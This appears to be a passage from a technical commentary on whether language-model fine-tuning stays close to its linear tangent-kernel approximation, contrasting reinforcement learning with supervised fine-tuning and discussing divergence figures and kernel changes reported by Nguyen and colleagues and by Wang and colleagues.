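The two kinds of training give very different results. A divergence of 12.7 means that the linear approximation gives the fine-tuned model's typical next word a probability hundreds of thousands of times too small. Nguyen and colleagues also computed tangent kernels on 256 examples for a model with 3 billion parameters. The relative changes in the kernels clustered near zero after reinforcement learning and were much more spread out after supervised fine-tuning.

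Their table gives reason to doubt their suggestion that the sparse updates of reinforcement learning are another sign of laziness. The Klear model kept more of its weights unchanged than two of the reinforcement-learning models, yet it had the largest divergence of all.

Comparing the small divergences with the divergence between the pretrained and fine-tuned models would show how much of the change the linear approximation captures. If reinforcement learning barely changes a model's predictions, those two models would already be close, and there would be little change for a linear correction to capture. Because the expansion uses the real model's final weights, a good match does not show that kernel regression with $K_0$ would have found the same solution.

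The large divergences for supervised fine-tuning seem to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also used supervised training but found stable kernels. The results probably differ because of how much the models had to learn. Wang and colleagues adapted finished models to narrow tasks, usually with about a thousand examples. The two supervised models in the table are general reasoning models, which required much larger changes to the models they started from. Whether fine-tuning is close to lazy therefore seems to depend partly on how far the new task takes the model from what it already does.

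The linear approximation also began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems and extended reinforcement learning from 512 to 2,048 steps. Over the same period, the model solved more of the problems that the pretrained model had never solved, but it got worse at easy ones.
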